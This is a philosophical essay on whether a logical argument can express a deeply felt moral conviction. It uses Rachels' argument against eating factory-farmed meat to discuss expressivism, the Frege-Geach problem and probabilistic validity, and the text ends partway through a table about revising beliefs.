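# Can a Logical Argument Express a Deeply Felt Moral Conviction?

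## What the question asks

The question is whether an argument, meaning a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, can express a deeply felt moral conviction or can only supply reasons for one. People sometimes reach a moral view by reasoning from premises, but they also sometimes hold one with great feeling and could not readily name the premises behind it. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the eighteenth century about how reasoning and feeling are related in morality, and psychologists have more recently run experiments on this.

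One example is "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", a ten-page essay by the American philosopher James Rachels, published in 2004, the year after his death. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) assigned it to undergraduates to find out whether it changed what they bought to eat. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, their paper on the study, summarises the essay's claim as being that people's enjoyment of meat does not justify the enormous suffering of factory-farmed animals.

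Rachels had been making this case since the 1970s. Rachels (1977), in *Vegetarianism and "The Other Weight Problem"*, began with perfume. Producers of musk kept civet cats in small cages in dark sheds, heated to 110°F, and scraped the musk from their genitals once a day for as long as the animals survived. The musk made the scent last a little longer. Causing suffering needs a good reason, Rachels reasoned, and pleasure in perfume is not a good enough one, so using animals in this way is wrong. People who learned the facts usually agreed. It surprised them to find that an exactly parallel argument applies to meat. Rachels returned to the argument in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and ethics* (1998), adding that since people could easily nourish themselves without these animals, taste seems to be the only reason left for eating them. Put together and numbered, the two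 statements come to this:

1. Causing suffering is wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it.
2. Factory farming causes animals great suffering.
3. The only reason for factory farming is that people enjoy the taste of the meat.
4. Enjoying a taste is not a good enough reason for causing great suffering.
5. Therefore, factory farming is wrong.
6. It is wrong to buy what a wrongful practice produces.
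7. Therefore, it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat.

Suppose two people, Martin and Judith, read this over lunch and accept every line. Martin says he can't fault it and finishes his chicken sandwich. If a friend asks him that evening whether it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, he will say that it seems to be, and mean it. Judith stops eating. She keeps thinking about the veal calves in Rachels' essay, in pens too small to turn round in. She is ashamed of what is in her fridge and does not know what she will cook for her family tomorrow.

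Both have real-life counterparts. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, cite the primatologist Jane Goodall, who says reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* converted her to vegetarianism. They also cite a survey in which philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, yet reported eating it at about the same rate. Neither piece of evidence is strong. The survey relied on professors' reports of their own diets, and Singer's book contains a long chapter on the cruelties of farming as well as arguments, so Goodall's conversion doesn't show which of the two persuaded her.

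### Validity, soundness and the moral premise

Lines 1 to 4 and line 6 are premises. Line 5 is a conclusion that also serves as a premise for line 7. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and one can test this by trying to imagine the premises true and the conclusion false. This argument needs line 3 to be valid. Without it, someone could accept lines 1, 2 and 4 and still hold that factory farming has some other justification, such as cheap food. The musk argument of 1977 has no such line, so it is not strictly valid as Rachels worded it, though most readers will fill the gap without noticing.

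A valid argument can have absurd premises, as in "All fish sing; trout are fish; so trout sing." A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, and critics dispute whether Rachels' argument is sound. Anyone who rejects line 7 has to reject a premise, and critics have challenged several. Ferguson (2026) reviews the common objections in *Vegetarianism and Veganism*. Some people object to line 3 on the grounds that humans need meat, which Ferguson thinks plainly false for most people. Others reply that meat belongs to a valuable way of life, but they must then explain why that value outweighs the suffering. Line 1 is also open to dispute when it is applied to animals. Contractarians, who hold that morality rests on agreements for mutual benefit, deny that morality protects creatures unable to make agreements.

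Line 6 is probably the easiest to challenge. Rachels never quite stated it, although in 1977 he wrote of a duty not to support cruelties by consuming their products. DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism*, faults the 2004 essay for not addressing how an institution's wrong bears on an individual's responsibility. Some philosophers accept line 5 but not line 6, because they think one shopper makes no difference to what producers do. Against them, Ferguson cites some economic research suggesting that producers respond even to small changes in demand, and adds that being complicit in a wrong may itself be wrong. The argument also would not apply to a farm whose animals did not suffer. A critic of such a farm would need a different argument, perhaps one based on animals' rights.

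These disputes do not explain the difference between Martin and Judith, since both think the argument sound.

Without lines 1, 4 and 6, the argument is only a description of how factory farming causes great suffering and people keep it going because they like the taste. A reader could agree with all of that and conclude nothing about right or wrong. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that moralists slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining "how this new relation can be a deduction from others". The usual lesson is that an argument for a moral conclusion needs at least one moral premise. Logicians can contrive exceptions ("Calves suffer; therefore either calves suffer or lying is wrong" is valid), but such a conclusion can't guide anyone's actions. Hume himself drew a much stronger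 conclusion, that reason does not discover the difference between vice and virtue at all. Someone who thinks reason can grasp the truth of line 1 can reject that conclusion, still accept the point about premises, and use line 1 as a moral premise.

Hume's gap limits what an argument can contribute. Reasoning can extend to a new case a moral commitment that the reader already has, or takes on in accepting the premises, but it cannot produce one from facts alone. If feeling enters through the argument, the moral premises are an obvious place to look for it. It is unlikely to enter at line 1, since Rachels thought that virtually everyone agreed with that line, and few people feel anything on reading it. To accept line 4, however, a reader has to weigh a taste against a life in a pen. Judith has pictured the pen, and she may be doing something that Martin is not when he accepts the same words.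 DeGrazia's complaint that the 2004 essay is inexplicit about its key moral assumption therefore has some force, because two readers can accept a vague moral premise and commit themselves to different things.

### Expressing, reporting, arousing and justifying

When Judith says, "How could anyone do that to a calf?", she is expressing her conviction, that is, voicing a state of mind she is in. When she tells a pollster, "I am strongly opposed to factory farming", she is reporting the conviction by stating that she has it. When she says to Martin, "Imagine never once being able to turn round", she is trying to arouse it in him. When he asks what exactly is wrong with factory farming and she replies, "It causes terrible suffering for the sake of a taste", she is justifying the conviction by giving a reason to think it correct.

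Each of these succeeds under different conditions. Whether the report is true depends on whether Judith really is opposed. Her exclamation could be insincere, but it would be odd to reply "that's false." Whether she arouses any feeling depends on Martin, and a copywriter who eats meat might do it better. Whether the justification succeeds depends on the facts and the moral premise behind it, not on what anyone feels. A single sentence can do several of these things, and often only the tone or the occasion shows which.

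Expressing a feeling is easily confused with reporting one, and Hume came close to confusing them. He wrote that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that you feel blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this makes every moral judgement a report about the speaker. If Judith calls factory farming wrong and a farmer denies it, each has then described their own feelings. Both descriptions may be accurate, so the two have not disagreed, which is hard to believe. This is one reason to hold that moral sentences express feelings rather than report them.

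People use arguments to do things, most obviously to justify a claim. The title question is whether someone who sets out premises and draws a conclusion can also express a deeply felt moral conviction by doing so. Evidence about whether arguments arouse feeling bears on this only indirectly, since listeners may be unmoved by a sincere argument or moved to tears by a cynical one.

### What a moral conviction is

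A moral conviction is a firm view about right and wrong, held with feeling and a readiness to act on it. The definition joins certainty, feeling and readiness to act because they usually occur together, but each can occur without the others. Someone may be certain that cheating an insurance company is wrong and feel nothing about it. A daughter deciding whether doctors should switch off her father's ventilator may feel strongly that it would be wrong but be far from sure. A shopkeeper who runs after a customer with forgotten change may act from habit, with little feeling and no thought of certainty. Strong feeling can also be quiet. Hume thought that moral feeling is commonly "so soft and gentle" that people mistake it for a thought. If he is right, Martin's calm is not strong evidence of a lack of feeling.

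Some philosophers use the term more broadly. *Expressivism and the Practicality of Moral Convictions* (Sinclair, 2007) defines a moral conviction as whatever state of mind a sincere moral statement expresses. Martin has a moral conviction by that standard, though probably not, or not yet, by the fuller definition. Sinclair also separates recognising a norm from embracing it. A person can know that etiquette forbids slurping soup without wanting to obey etiquette, and Sinclair sees no reason to assume that moral norms are different. Martin may have recognised that morality forbids his sandwich without embracing that norm.

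Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, Judith believes that factory farming is wrong, and she is mistaken if it isn't. Expressivism is the view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval and do not describe facts. Expressivists typically add that people voice these attitudes to bring their attitudes into agreement with one another's. Emotivism is the early form of expressivism.

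Sinclair explains the contrast between beliefs and desires by what each is for. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so the belief that it is raining fails if it is sunny. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the desire, so someone who wants poverty to end has made no error if it continues. On a simple expressivist account, Judith's judgement resembles a desire for a world without factory farms.

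The title question remains open under both expressivism, which seems to favor a yes, and cognitivism, which seems to favor a no. In the expressivist's sense, every sincere moral statement expresses an attitude, including Martin's mild "yes, it seems to be", so expressivism alone doesn't settle what is special about a deeply felt conviction. A cognitivist can allow that a belief brings strong feeling with it. Sinclair describes the possibility of a single "hybrid" state that describes the world as a belief does and also has a non-descriptive side. He uses it to argue that expressivists need more than the fact that moral convictions move people to make their case.

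### Three questions in one

The first difficulty is about logic. An argument is valid, as defined above, if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. That definition suits beliefs, which can be true or false. But if line 4 expresses disapproval of causing great suffering for a taste, and disapproval is neither true nor false, it is unclear how anything could follow from it. The question is then whether attitudes can stand in logical relations to one another. If they cannot, either expressivism is false or people who argue about right and wrong are not really inferring anything when they seem to be.

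Martin's sandwich raises the question of whether accepting a conclusion moves a person to act. Hume wrote that abstruse reasoning may silence an opponent without convincing them, and that its conclusions vanish outside the study "like the phantoms of the night on the appearance of the morning". He hoped for better from reasoning about morals, because people care about the subject. Martin's case is a setback for that hope, but his behaviour has several possible explanations. Perhaps he has not really accepted line 7. Motivational internalists may suspect this, because they hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Perhaps he felt slightly motivated but hunger outweighed it, in which case his behaviour is a poor guide to his state of mind. Or perhaps a person can accept a moral conclusion completely and feel no motivation at all.

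Suppose, finally, that Martin does give up meat, because he trusts Judith and she has told him that eating it is wrong. He now acts as she does, and he may even feel guilty when he lapses. But if someone asks him why, he can only say that Judith told him so. A conclusion is a person's own when that person understands it, feels its force and is ready to defend it, which seems to take more than granting that it follows. Rachels, by contrast, said that an argument of Singer's had made him a vegetarian. He had once found the idea that eating meat is wrong "implausible and even faintly ridiculous", but he went on to defend it in print for more than twenty-five years.

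## Evidence from logic: whether attitudes can be premises and conclusions

A moral conviction can be the conclusion of an argument only if it can follow from premises. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements cannot. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks. On his view, "Stealing money is wrong" therefore states nothing, and nobody can contradict it, though other people may feel differently about theft.

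Ayer held that moral judgements express feelings and do not report them, and he thought this answered most of the objections to earlier theories. It did not answer G. E. Moore's objection that people could then never argue about questions of value. Ayer accepted this consequence and denied that it was absurd. When people seem to argue about values, he wrote, they are arguing about facts. They say that the other person has mistaken someone's motive, misjudged the effects of an act or overlooked the circumstances, and they hope that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in feeling. He thought it usually does, because most people argue with others who had the same moral education. When it doesn't, they say that the other person has an undeveloped moral sense, and finally resort to abuse.

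On this account, Judith and Martin can argue about whether factory farming causes great suffering and whether taste is the only reason for it. They cannot argue about line 4 of Rachels' argument, that enjoying a taste is not a good enough reason for causing great suffering. Rachels could only voice it and hope his readers felt the same. Yet he got them to condemn the perfume trade before he told them that meat was the same sort of case. Ayer allowed for this kind of argument. If an opponent condemns all acts of a certain type, he said, one can show that a particular act belongs to the type, and the opponent "must, in order to be consistent", react to it in the same way. But he did not explain what consistency between feelings is. An uncle who adores one of his two noisy nephews and can't stand the other has not contradicted himself. If condemning the perfume trade but not meat is a stricter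 kind of inconsistency, then feelings have some logic, and Ayer needed to explain it. He never gave up the theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made emotivism easier to believe. *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (Stevenson, 1937) lists three requirements for an account of "good". People must be able to disagree about what is good. Goodness must have a "magnetism", so that anyone who recognises a thing as good becomes more inclined to act in its favour. And science alone must not be able to settle what is good, for instance by counting votes. Stevenson thought earlier theories failed because they took moral judgements to describe people's attitudes, when the main use of such judgements is to change them. He compared this to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. A text in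 the Gifford Archives gives his translation of "truthfulness is good" as "I approve of truthfulness; do so too", where the first half reports the speaker's attitude and the second tries to change the listener's.

This allowed for moral disagreement, which Ayer had denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of two people who want to dine together, one somewhere with music and the other somewhere quiet. Neither has a false belief, but they have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude. Most moral disputes also involve disagreement in belief. For example, a union and a company may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen as well as whether wages should go up. But the disagreement in attitude is what makes the dispute a moral one, and it can continue even after both sides agree on every fact. Yale denied Stevenson tenure,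 apparently because he had concluded that reason may be unable to settle some moral disputes.

Stevenson's account of reasons is harder to accept. *Charles L. Stevenson* (2013), an online profile, quotes his view that once a dispute no longer rests on differences of belief, a reason is any statement of fact that a speaker "considers likely to alter attitudes". Suppose Judith tells Martin that the colleague he hopes to ask out is a vegetarian. If she thinks this will make him less willing to eat his sandwich, then on Stevenson's account it is a reason against factory farming, just as the facts about the calves are. Stevenson said that he was only describing how people use moral words, and Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, argues that most of his critics have read him too hastily. But people do distinguish between these two kinds of reason when they argue, so a description of moral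 argument ought to include the distinction. Stanley Cavell later attacked Stevenson on related grounds.

### Hare's prescriptions and Foot's objection

R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, wanted to keep both strict logic and the link between moral judgement and action. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he pointed out that one command can follow from another. "Take all the boxes to the station" and "This is one of the boxes" yield "Take this to the station". He thought moral judgements resemble universal commands. To say that one ought not to steal is to tell everyone, including the speaker, not to steal in any situation of that sort. An argument for a moral conclusion is then an ordinary syllogism, with a universal prescription as one premise and a fact as the other.

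In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied this to a man who is thinking of having his debtor jailed, as the law allows, and who himself owes money to somebody else. If the man judges that he ought to jail his debtor, he must also prescribe that his own creditor jail him, because the cases are alike. He doesn't want that, so he has to withdraw the judgement. The argument needs no moral premise, only his own wishes and the requirement to prescribe universally. Hare admitted that it fails against a Nazi who thinks that Jews ought to die and who sincerely says that he ought to die too if he turns out to be Jewish, because this man accepts the consequence. Such people, whom Hare called fanatics and thought rare, have the most deeply felt convictions of anyone in his examples.

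Philippa Foot had already objected in *Moral Arguments* (1958) that, on both Stevenson's and Hare's accounts, nobody can lose a moral argument if they get the facts right and avoid contradiction. On Stevenson's account, each speaker decides which facts support a judgement, since "support" is only a psychological connection. On Hare's, everyone eventually falls back on a principle that they simply assert and an opponent may simply deny. We don't describe other arguments this way. Someone who has heard the whole case for a round earth has to answer it, and cannot just ask why he should accept the conclusion.

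Foot's counterexample was rudeness. "Rude" expresses disapproval, so it is an evaluative word by the emotivists' own tests. But behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and a person who grants that it does this cannot deny that it is rude. Nor can he think a man rude for walking slowly up to a front door. He can say so, just as he can say that he is sitting on a pile of hay and point to its four wooden legs and hard back as proof, but he does not really think either thing. So a factual premise can lead to an evaluative conclusion. A speaker who accepted the premise but held back because he did not yet feel disapproving would have misunderstood what evidence is. Foot wrote that evidence "is not a sort of medicine" and that one's business is to act on it without waiting for the right state of mind.

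She thought that moral words depend on harm and benefit much as "rude" depends on offence. If people forbade looking at hedgehogs by moonlight and admitted that the rule was pointless, it would not be a moral rule, not even a strange one. Nietzsche said that he wanted more suffering, but he counts as a moralist because he tied suffering to strength and individuality, which people can recognise as goods.

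Foot's rudeness example is a good one, but it may not carry over to the word "wrong". Foot allowed that someone could give up the whole practice of calling things polite and rude, but someone who gives up the word "wrong" still has to decide what to eat. Even if harm must count against a practice, this does not settle whether harm to a calf counts as much as harm to a child, or how much harm the pleasure of a meal can outweigh. Rachels' critics resist him on these points. Hare's creditor does at least have something to answer, so Hare's 1963 argument partly meets Foot's challenge, but it does not do so in the case of the fanatic. Foot had asked how a man who thinks torture permissible is supposed to have dealt with the objection that torture harms people, and she could ask the same about the fanatic.

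Her remark about medicine seems to me the most useful part of the paper for this question. If Martin tells Judith that the facts about the calves leave him cold, he has told her something about himself but nothing about whether those facts count against factory farming.

### Geach's example

Peter Geach, a British logician, raised an objection that requires no view about harm. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, imagined a father reasoning with a child. His first premise was general, about doing any bad thing, but only one case of it matters here:

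1. If tormenting the cat is bad, then it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. Therefore, it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

Nobody could doubt that this is valid. Logicians call the pattern modus ponens: if p, then q; p; so q.

Ayer's theory easily explains line 2, where the father expresses his disapproval of tormenting the cat. But he doesn't condemn anything in line 1. He could say it before deciding whether tormenting the cat is bad, and so could someone who approves of tormenting cats. If the function of "bad" is to express disapproval, the word must mean something else after "if", where it doesn't express any.

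If "bad" changes its meaning partway through, the father's argument is no better than this one: if Tom is at the bank, he will get his feet wet; Tom is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so he will get his feet wet. To reach line 3, the father has to assert in line 2 exactly what he supposed in the first half of line 1, and line 3 has to match the second half of line 1. So "bad" must keep a single meaning throughout, and because the father condemns nothing in line 1, that meaning cannot be the act of condemning.

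Geach took the point from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a person can assert a thought or merely entertain it without changing its content. This is why the problem is called the "Frege-Geach problem". *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) traces Geach's first version of it to a 1960 article. Geach gave Hare credit for at least trying to explain how something other than a statement could be a premise. But commands do not fit after "if". "If don't torment the cat, then don't get your brother to" is not grammatical English, and Geach thought Hare's logic of commands was unlikely to cover such cases.

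Geach was attacking a theory of what moral words mean. He granted that a person who asserts that something is bad may be condemning it, as long as this isn't treated as an alternative to saying something true or false. A cognitivist can therefore allow that the father voices real anger at line 2 while also putting forward a premise. The "if" line is the only one where he cannot be voicing that anger. Similarly, a farmer who thinks his own practices are blameless can calmly assert line 6 of the argument about meat, that it is wrong to buy what a wrongful practice produces.

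### Attempts at a logic of attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Simon Blackburn replied that line 1 expresses an attitude about which disapprovals belong together. The father can hold this attitude without disapproving of tormenting the cat. He approves when people who disapprove of tormenting the cat also disapprove of getting a brother to do it. Suppose his daughter shares this attitude and disapproves of tormenting the cat, but has no objection to sending her brother to do it. Her attitudes then do not fit together by her own standards, a condition Blackburn called a fractured sensibility.

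Crispin Wright objected in 1988 that the daughter's fault is moral, and that a theory of validity needs a logical one. She lacks a combination of attitudes that she approves of. People who disapprove of envy but feel envious are in the same position, and they have not contradicted themselves. Blackburn's account also seems to count some invalid arguments as valid. Suppose line 1 is replaced with "It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without also disapproving of getting your brother to do it." Line 3 no longer follows, because the new premise judges a pattern of feeling, which might be wrong because it sets a bad example, even if sending the brother were harmless. But the new premise appears to express the same attitude as the old one. Blackburn later changed his account, so that accepting line 1 commits a person either to rejecting its first half or to accepting its second. This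 is closer to logic, but it leaves open what it is to reject a moral sentence.

*The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014), a conference paper, tries to define inconsistency for attitudes directly. Two attitudes are inconsistent if no possible world fulfils both. Favouring execution for murder is consistent with opposing it for manslaughter, since a country could execute people for one and not the other. The paper then considers an argument close to Rachels': all cruel practices are wrong; factory farming is a cruel practice; so factory farming is wrong. If factory farming is cruel by its nature, someone who disapproves of all cruel practices but approves of factory farming has inconsistent attitudes. The argument is then "attitudinally valid" for that person.

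The definition applies to people who approve of factory farming, but it doesn't obviously apply to people who accept both premises and have no feelings about factory farming, because they have no second attitude to clash with the first. Such people are probably more common. The paper's examples also rely on the factual premise being true, whereas in ordinary logic an argument can be valid even when every premise is false.

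A theory that handles the indifferent man has to distinguish a lack of disapproval from the view that something is not wrong. This turns out to be surprisingly hard. Nicholas Unwin brought out the difficulty in 1999 by counting the places where "not" can go, and Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, set it out in much this way:

| Judgement | Expressivist version |
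|---|---|
| Ann thinks that tormenting the cat is wrong | Ann disapproves of tormenting the cat |
| Ann does not think that tormenting the cat is wrong | Ann does not disapprove of tormenting the cat |
| Ann thinks that not tormenting the cat is wrong | Ann disapproves of not tormenting the cat |
| Ann thinks that tormenting the cat is not wrong | ? |

The second row is true of Ann even if she has never thought about cats, so it can't stand in for the fourth. Expressivists can say that in the fourth row Ann tolerates tormenting the cat. They then have to explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it, as "not wrong" is inconsistent with "wrong". Even if that seems obvious, they will need further attitudes for "wrong or unkind", "wrong if anyone is watching" and every other complex sentence. Each attitude must be inconsistent with just the right others, and expressivists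 can't simply assume that all of these attitudes exist.

Mark Schroeder's solution adds a place for the missing "not", as Mabrito (2009) explains in a review of Schroeder's *Being For*. In his account, to think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming for stealing, where "being for" is a single attitude that behaves rather like intending. To think that stealing is not wrong is to be for *not* blaming for it. To think that not stealing is wrong is to be for blaming for *not* stealing. This makes all the rows of the table different.

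The theory also accounts for the cat argument. Line 1 expresses being for a choice of two things: either not blaming for tormenting the cat, or blaming for getting your brother to do it. Line 2 expresses being for blaming for tormenting the cat. Someone who accepts both lines but thinks getting your brother to do it is not wrong is for three things that nobody could carry out together. This is like intending to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of it in York. It looks much more like a contradiction than a fractured sensibility does.

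Schroeder's account runs into trouble with sentences that mix morals and facts. "Stealing is wrong or the sky is blue", "Stealing is not wrong" and "The sky is not blue" are inconsistent together, and his explanation works only if all three express the same attitude. So even the belief that the sky is blue has to be a case of being for something. Schroeder suggested being for proceeding as if the sky is blue. But then "The sky is not blue" expresses being for *not* proceeding as if it is blue, an attitude that would also fit someone with no opinion about the sky. He repaired this by having each sentence express a pair of attitudes. Schroeder saw, and Incurvati and Schlöder also point out, that the repair makes "Murder might be wrong" express the same thing as "Murder is wrong". Schroeder is not an expressivist, and he took these problems as grounds for pessimism about the whole programme.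 Mabrito thinks Schroeder dismissed toleration too quickly. Disapproving of a thing while tolerating it might have the same fault as holding contradictory beliefs, perhaps that the two attitudes have aims that cannot both succeed. Mabrito offers this as a sketch, and working it out would require saying what the aim of disapproval is.

Hybrid theories avoid much of this by letting a moral sentence express a belief as well as an attitude. On a simple version, the father disapproves of anything that causes pointless pain, and "Tormenting the cat is bad" expresses both that disapproval and the belief that tormenting the cat causes pointless pain. Line 1 expresses the same general disapproval and the belief that if the first act causes pointless pain, so does the second. The three beliefs then form an ordinary valid argument. Michael Ridge's ecumenical expressivism is a more sophisticated theory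 of this kind. On the version Carr describes, "X is good" has the content that any acceptable standard would rank X highly, and Carr thinks this gives the theory an advantage in dealing with the Frege-Geach problem.

Incurvati and Schlöder object that hybrid theories never properly explain how the two parts of a moral judgement are connected. The simple version also has a drawback for anyone who hoped feeling would play a part in the inference. The disapproval is the same at every line, and the argument's validity depends only on the beliefs.

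Incurvati and Schlöder's own theory, inferential expressivism, places the attitude in the rules for using a sentence rather than in the sentence itself. They begin with the word "not". Someone who asks himself "Is it raining?" and answers "No!" expresses dissent, and that "No!" cannot appear in an "if" clause. The word "not" can, so it does not itself express dissent. Its meaning is given partly by the rule that someone who assents to "It is not raining" may infer dissent from "It is raining". They treat "wrong" in the same way. Someone who assents to "Tormenting the cat is wrong" may infer disapproval of tormenting the cat, and someone who disapproves of it may infer the assent.

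In the cat example, the father assents to lines 1 and 2. The usual rule for "if" then leads him to assent to line 3, and the rule for "wrong" (or "bad") leads him to disapprove of getting the little brother to do it. The "if" clause itself never requires him to disapprove of anything, and "not" works the same way in moral and factual sentences. *Reasoning with Attitude* (2023) extends the approach into a general theory of meaning.

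Of these replies, this one seems to handle Geach's example most naturally, but one of its rules is open to doubt. A man from a strict chapel family may still disapprove of dancing years after deciding that there is nothing wrong with it. Ayer himself noticed that people can admit to approving of what is bad without contradicting themselves. Incurvati and Schlöder say in a footnote that by "disapproval" they mean whatever attitude "wrong" expresses, so they can answer that the man's unease is something else. That protects the rule but makes it less clear that anybody feels the attitude it refers to.

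They also hold that a person who accepts the premises may not be in the state of mind that follows from them, but is committed to it. If someone points out the inference, he must either accept the result or admit to a mistake. On this view, Martin's acceptance of the argument about meat commits him to disapproving of his sandwich, and if he goes on feeling nothing, he has not yet done what he is committed to doing. *Reasoning in attitudes*, a paper on how people reason with preferences and intentions, distinguishes reasoning *in* attitudes, which forms a new attitude, from reasoning *about* attitudes, which only discovers something about them. Martin could discover that he is committed to disapproval without coming to disapprove.

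### From a moral premise to a factual conclusion

All of these replies concern arguments with moral conclusions. In *Non-Cognitivism and Wishful Thinking* (2002), Cian Dorr asked about arguments that have a moral premise and a factual conclusion. His character Edgar accepts that if lying is wrong, liars will suffer for it in the afterlife. He later comes to think that lying is wrong, and concludes that liars will suffer in the afterlife. The argument is valid, and if Edgar has good grounds for both premises, it seems reasonable for him to believe the conclusion. But if expressivism is true, only an attitude of his has changed, something akin to a desire. He has then formed a belief about the world because his feelings about lying changed, which looks like wishful thinking.

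Dorr's question also arises in cases that don't involve the afterlife. Suppose Martin trusts his daughter's school and accepts that if keeping hens in cages is wrong, the school kitchen does not buy eggs from caged hens. After a long talk with Judith, he decides that keeping hens in cages is wrong. The question is whether this change in Martin's feelings could entitle him to conclude that the kitchen does not buy eggs from caged hens.

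David Enoch and James Lenman both replied in 2003 that it could, because of what it takes to be justified in accepting the "if" premise. Martin has good grounds for that premise only if he has reason to expect the school's moral views to match those he would reach himself. In that case, his new conviction that cages are wrong is evidence about the school, much as his laughing at a film is evidence that his sister will like it. His belief about the eggs rests on this evidence. The reply works well for Martin and the school, but less well if he accepted the "if" premise on a friend's word and had never wondered how reliable his own feelings were. Martin also takes his conclusion to follow from the wrongness of cages, whereas on this account it is the fact that he now thinks them wrong that supports it.

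Expressivists can also accept the inference and deny that it is wishful. A wishful thinker believes something because he would like it to be true. Martin changed his mind by attending to the hens, and he may not care where the school gets its eggs. This answers the charge of wishfulness, but Dorr can still ask why an attitude without any claim to truth should be a guide to what is in the kitchen. Hybrid theorists can answer Dorr most easily, because on their view Martin has also gained a belief about cages, and one belief can support another. So Dorr's argument is strongest against the simplest expressivism, on which a moral premise is only a feeling.

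### Emotions as conclusions

In *Arguments for and against Emotions*, David Hitchcock (2026) proposes that some arguments have an emotion as their conclusion, with no moral statement in between. His first example is Socrates, who on the last day of his life rubs a sore leg and exclaims at how strangely pleasure is related to pain. Socrates's grounds are that the two never come to a person together, yet whoever chases one is almost always bound to catch the other. A more familiar case is the driver who complains that the car in front did not signal left until the light turned green, and adds, "How infuriating!" Rewriting this conclusion as "I am furious" would turn an expression into a report. If the speaker is calm, the report is false, but the exclamation may still be justified.

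Since an exclamation is neither true nor false, Hitchcock replaces truth with acceptability, meaning worthiness of acceptance. Each emotion has a condition that makes it a legitimate response: injustice for anger, danger for fear, loss for sadness, something unexpected for surprise. An expression of emotion follows from a description of a situation if the description shows that the condition is met. People also argue against emotions, usually by denying that the condition is met, as in "Don't be afraid, it isn't dangerous." Telling a diner that anger won't make the waiter more helpful is a different kind of argument, because it gives the diner a reason to keep quiet without showing that the anger is undeserved.

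Judith could therefore argue like this: "That calf will never be able to turn round, and all for the sake of a flavour. How outrageous!" On Hitchcock's account, her outburst is a conclusion that can follow from what she said before it. But it follows only if treating a calf in this way is unjust, and that brings back Rachels' line 4 as a rule about when anger is legitimate. Anyone who rejects line 4 will reject the rule. The gap Hume complained of remains, but it now lies between the facts and the anger.

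Hitchcock also separates the argument from the feelings of the person giving it. Socrates had spent a lifetime asking about such things and may have noticed the link between pleasure and pain decades before his last day. If so, it did not surprise him that day, but surprise was still a legitimate response. A listener can accept the conclusion just as calmly, agreeing that the driver was inconsiderate without getting irritated. Martin could accept "How outrageous!" in this way, and under Hitchcock's theory his acceptance would lack nothing.

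So an argument can conclude with the outburst characteristic of a conviction, and Judith can express her conviction by giving such an argument. Logic can show that her anger fits what she has described, or that Martin is committed to disapproving of what he eats, but not whether either of them feels anything, or how strongly. If the father replaced "bad" with "monstrous" throughout the argument about the cat, the argument would be just as valid.

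The validity of an argument also doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises. A man who is certain that there is nothing wrong with his lunch may respond to a valid argument that eating it is wrong by concluding that a premise is false. Judith could do the same with a valid argument that calves do not matter, and she would probably look for a false premise before she gave up her conviction that they do.

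## Evidence from probability and justification: when a conviction outweighs the premises

Judith might reject a premise because she rejects the conclusion, running the argument backwards. This is logically consistent, as long as she doesn't accept all the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion. Philosophers say that one philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Modus ponens is the form of the father's argument about the cat. Modus tollens goes from "if p, then q" and "not q" to "not p". Williamson (2022), in *One philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens*, points out that the two sides agree on the "if" premise and that both inferences are valid, so their logical form can't settle which one to make.

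Harman (1984) concluded from cases like this that reasoning is a way of revising one's beliefs, which can mean giving up old ones as well as gaining new ones. Believing the premises therefore does not oblige anyone to believe the conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes.

### The arithmetic of a valid argument

Martin has a brother, Neil, who raises pigs indoors. Martin tries a short version of Rachels' argument on him:

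1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for the sake of a taste.
2. Factory farming causes great suffering for the sake of a taste.
3. Therefore, factory farming is wrong.

Suppose Neil is 90% sure of each of two premises, taken by itself, and 95% sure that there is nothing wrong with factory farming. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, defines the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Neil's premises have an uncertainty of 0.1 each, so he should give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.8, but he gives it 0.05.

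Edgington credits the logician Ernest Adams with first seeing the importance of the rule, and explains it with a matchbox. The box is one unit long, and two broken matches measure 0.9 and 0.8. Their combined length is 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The box stands for all the possibilities, each match for those in which one premise is true, and the overlap for those in which both are true. Neil's premises each have a probability of 0.9, so his matches are both 0.9 long and must overlap by at least 0.8. The conclusion is true wherever both premises are true, so its probability is at least 0.8.

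If Neil wants to keep the conclusion at 0.05, the uncertainties of his premises have to add up to at least 0.95. He has several ways of putting his beliefs in order:

| What Neil does | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (inconsistent) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Accepts the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
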